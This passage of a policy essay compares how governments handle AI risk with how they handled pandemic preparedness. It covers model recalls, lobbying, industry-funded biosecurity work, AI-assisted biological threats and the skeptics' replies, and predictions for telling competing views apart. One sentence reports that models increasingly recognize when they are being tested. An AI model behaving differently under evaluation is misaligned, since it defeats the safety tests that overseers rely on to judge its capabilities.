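Some differences between AI and pandemics could make the forecast of neglect wrong, so they are worth considering by Steven Byrnes's test. The most important is that a government can order a company to withdraw a model, as the US did in June 2026, but has no such direct control over a virus. Officials can also act on AI before anybody has been harmed, at little immediate cost to the government. These differences make both useful prevention and overreaction easier.

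Such orders can't stop people from running open-weight models they have already downloaded. Most specialized tools for designing proteins and other biological parts are also open-source, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, so their makers can't recall them.

AI companies also have money and a strong interest in how AI is regulated. Conversable Economist's *Prepping for the next pandemic* (2025) quotes the economist Alex Tabarrok on what an organized industry can get from the government. American airlines spent more than $100 million on lobbying in the year before COVID-19, and the government then spent some $60 billion on programs to pay furloughed airline staff. By contrast, Operation Warp Speed, the program to develop vaccines quickly, was new and had few organized supporters.

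Pandemic preparedness mainly lacked advocates, whereas strict rules on AI will have rich opponents. AI companies don't oppose all regulation, and Honigsbaum reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk echoed Amodei's call for industry-wide guardrails in September. But a company can sincerely want rules and still lobby against the expensive ones. Emergency action against a particular model seems easier than anything governments could do about a virus, but costly permanent rules may be harder to pass than pandemic preparedness measures were.

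### Companies that pay for safety

Nobody makes money from influenza pandemics the way AI companies do from AI, so no industry had a similar reason to pay for pandemic safety. AI companies do pay for some safety work. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, are supporting Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab. *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (Cabinet Office, 2026) describes it as an independent non-profit that will start by working on detecting biological threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. The companies are contributing computing, credits for using their models, access to restricted models and technical support. These may be very useful to the lab's scientists, but they can't fund sewage-testing networks or nurses' salaries.

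Private help can also give governments an excuse to do less, as happened in France once employers were responsible for respirators. Gounder (2026) points out in *Anthropic report* that Anthropic's block on the five groups of scientists was voluntary and not backed by law. A company could drop such a policy without a vote or public debate. Andersen had nearly the opposite worry, that a company can shut down research based on its own judgment of what is dangerous. A law that set out what companies must block and how scientists could appeal would address both concerns.

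### No record of how often it happens

Fan and colleagues used past cases to estimate the expected annual loss from influenza, but nobody can do this for AI catastrophe. Honigsbaum puts the range of expert estimates of the chance of human extinction at 1% to 50%.

Quiet years don't narrow that range much. A person with no idea of the yearly chance might use Laplace's rule, which puts it at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* years without the event. That gives 1 in 6 after four quiet years and 1 in 12 after ten. But the rule assumes that the chance stays the same, and a quiet year with weak systems is poor evidence about stronger ones.

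An official can cite the lack of a numerical estimate of AI risk as a reason to leave AI off a risk register, or as a reason to act, as the US health secretary did in 1976. The lack of an estimate probably makes neglect more likely when the public isn't paying attention, and a drastic response more likely after an incident. A better estimate might change less than one would hope, since having a fairly good one for pandemics didn't keep the mask stockpile full.

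### Preventing it or coping with it

Most of the pandemic supplies that governments neglected were for use after an outbreak had begun. With AI, much of the work is meant to prevent the disaster, by testing models, securing them and restricting what they will do. Masks expire, but preventive laws usually stay in force until somebody repeals them.

The tests behind the rules can become outdated faster than a respirator expires, though. According to Transformer, leading models were getting near-perfect scores by 2023 on two common tests of dangerous biological knowledge. Researchers then wrote a harder test of practical laboratory troubleshooting, and in 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on it. Models have also become better at recognizing when they are being tested, which makes the results harder to interpret. If a government passes a good law but then neglects its testers,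 the rules could stay in force while the tests no longer detect much.

### Biological attacks with AI's help

Pandemic preparedness protects against one kind of AI catastrophe. If somebody used AI to make a virus and released it, doctors would need the same masks, tests and vaccines as in a natural outbreak. Tabarrok (2026), in *Pandemic Preparation is AI Safety*, compares AI's help to having a tutor instead of a manual, and thinks it obvious that this help makes preparing for pandemics more valuable.

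In *Pandemic Preparation Without Romance*, Tabarrok (2025) blames the poor response to COVID-19 on short-sighted voters, bureaucratic gridlock and fear of blame, and looks for policies that would work despite them. He proposes testing sewage for new diseases and developing vaccines in advance for the viruses most likely to cause outbreaks. He cites an estimate that taking one vaccine for each of 11 such viruses through early human trials would cost $2.8 billion to $3.7 billion in total. He also proposes a pandemic trust fund of, say, $250 billion in government bonds, which would provide $7.5 billion a year at 3% interest. Officials could spend from the fund in an emergency without waiting for Congress.

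Tabarrok thinks these measures need little continued attention. That is plausible for vaccine research, since the knowledge lasts, but sewage testing needs staff every year, and a later Congress could spend the fund on something else. The fund's interest would also have to come from public money.

In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Raj Panjabi (2026) is more concerned with deciding in advance when to act. In 2023 a strain of H5N1 bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. Panjabi says he advised against alerting the president because officials had already agreed that sustained spread between people would be the trigger, and local hospital data showed no sign of it.

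For AI, Panjabi is watching for three developments:

- Someone without advanced training uses AI to solve laboratory problems that used to need an expert. He wants independent evaluators to test models before release.
- Someone orders a dangerous AI-designed sequence from a DNA supplier or runs it through an automated laboratory. He wants design tools to mark their output so that investigators can trace it.
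- AI greatly reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires. He wants more screening of DNA orders and automated laboratories.

These are sensible things to watch for, but the measures he attaches to them mostly help detect the trigger, and governments would need them beforehand. He gives less detail about what officials should do on the day they find a trigger, and that detail was the strength of the Cambodian example.

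Work on screening has also been left unfinished. According to Transformer, President Biden issued a requirement for federally funded researchers, President Trump replaced it with a plan for broader rules, and the deadline for writing those rules passed. Panjabi writes that a bipartisan Senate bill to require screening has not moved since January 2026.

### The skeptics' reply

Many biologists think the danger is exaggerated. In an essay excerpted in Belshaw's *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon*, Claus Wilke, who has designed viruses computationally, argues that an attack killing millions is not a worry for at least a few decades. Viruses tend to be either very deadly or very contagious. Seasonal flu infects the upper airways and spreads easily, while H5N1 infects the lower lungs, which makes it more severe but less contagious. Wilke sees no reason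 to think AI could overcome this tradeoff without a long program of experiments.

AI may not help beginners much. Transformer describes a trial in which 153 novices attempted biology laboratory tasks with either a mid-2025 AI model or only the internet. Between 5% and 7% of each group completed the three core tasks, and the model made no significant difference. But that model is now well over a year old, and most of the experts Transformer interviewed were more worried about people who already have training.

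The trade-off between deadliness and contagion doesn't always hold either. Smallpox spread well and killed about 30% of those who caught it. Wilke also doubts that a designed virus could do more damage than COVID-19 did, but that is limited reassurance, since COVID-19 killed many millions of people.

In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, Kaelber (2026), who works on AI-assisted bioengineering, thinks AI can't yet invent a virus from nothing but can help moderately skilled people change existing ones. In a related task, designing proteins that bind to a target, about one design in a thousand worked in 2022 and about half did in 2025. He expects that slowing the most advanced chatbots would do little, because other AI tools matter more in this field. He calls the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses the cornerstone of defense.

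Wilke and Kaelber disagree about the threat but largely agree on how to protect against it. Wilke wants disease surveillance, vaccination, antiviral research and cleaner indoor air whatever the origin of a virus. The case for preparedness doesn't depend much on who is right about AI. If natural pandemics cost $60 billion a year on average, the National Academy of Medicine's $4.5 billion program breaks even by preventing 7.5% of that loss. If AI adds a tenth to that loss, the program needs to prevent only 6.8% of the total. AI would have to add much more than a tenth to make a bad investment worthwhile.

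Another objection is that pandemic spending is a poor defense against a deliberate attack. Mauroni quotes Junaid Nabi, who argues that American genetic surveillance looks for natural variants and could miss a designed sequence unlike that of any known organism. Nabi also thinks that funding the national stockpile takes money from tracking DNA orders and suspicious equipment purchases. Mauroni replies that a natural pandemic is much more likely and deserves the money. Nabi is right that masks can't help identify an attacker, but governments can fund both kinds of defense. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) puts DNA screening, detection, attribution and emergency response in a single framework.

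Pandemic preparedness also protects against biological attacks made with AI, so we can check directly, without an analogy, whether governments are neglecting that risk. The US health department laid off nearly a quarter of its staff in 2025, according to Transformer. Whatever the reasons for the cuts, they probably left the country less able to cope with a virus made with AI.

### How to tell which view is right

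The four views on the pandemic precedent lead to different predictions about what will happen after the next AI incidents. The predictions in the table are extensions of the arguments for each view, because few of the people who hold these views have stated predictions this specific.

| View | Money voted after an incident | Findings from exercises | Rules after a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dread does not protect | Mostly gone within three years | Most stay unfinished | Lapse or go unenforced |
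| Dread causes overreaction | Stays or grows, even without another incident | Officials act quickly on the most frightening ones, whatever the cost | Stay or tighten |
| Governments prepare for the wrong event | Lasts, but goes to the kind of incident that already happened | Officials finish them, and a different emergency exposes other gaps | Stay, but fit only the last incident |
| The comparison predicts little | Varies with who is in office | No steady pattern | No steady pattern |

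Loss of funding is the easiest of these causes to measure. The US stockpile's annual funding fell 24%, after inflation, in the three years after 2010, so a fall of a quarter or more in an AI program's budget over three years would resemble the pandemic record. The American testing center could receive up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, but that amount was not guaranteed, according to Federal Budget IQ. If Congress raises that limit after an incident, the center's budget three years later will show whether the pattern has repeated. A similar check on Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab could be made in October 2029, and it should include how much of the companies' promised help arrived.

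Exercises are harder to use as evidence because a government can avoid leaving findings unaddressed by holding no exercise, or hide them by keeping the results secret. If a government published the findings of an AI exercise and addressed most of them within four years, that would be a clear improvement on Cygnus and would count against the first view.

False alarms would be the best test of whether governments neglect AI risk or overreact to it, because the two views predict opposite outcomes. But people will disagree about what counts as a false alarm unless they define it beforehand. It could be defined as a case in which a government restricts a model because of a suspected ability, and later testing finds that the model never had it. If the restriction is still in force two years later, or has spread to other models, that would support Breyer's account of how rules become entrenched.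 The outcome would look more like pandemic neglect if the government lifts the restriction and also cuts the testing that could justify the next one.

A single case would be weak evidence because Piper could attribute it to chance, but it would be much harder for her to explain several cases in different countries that all had the same outcome.
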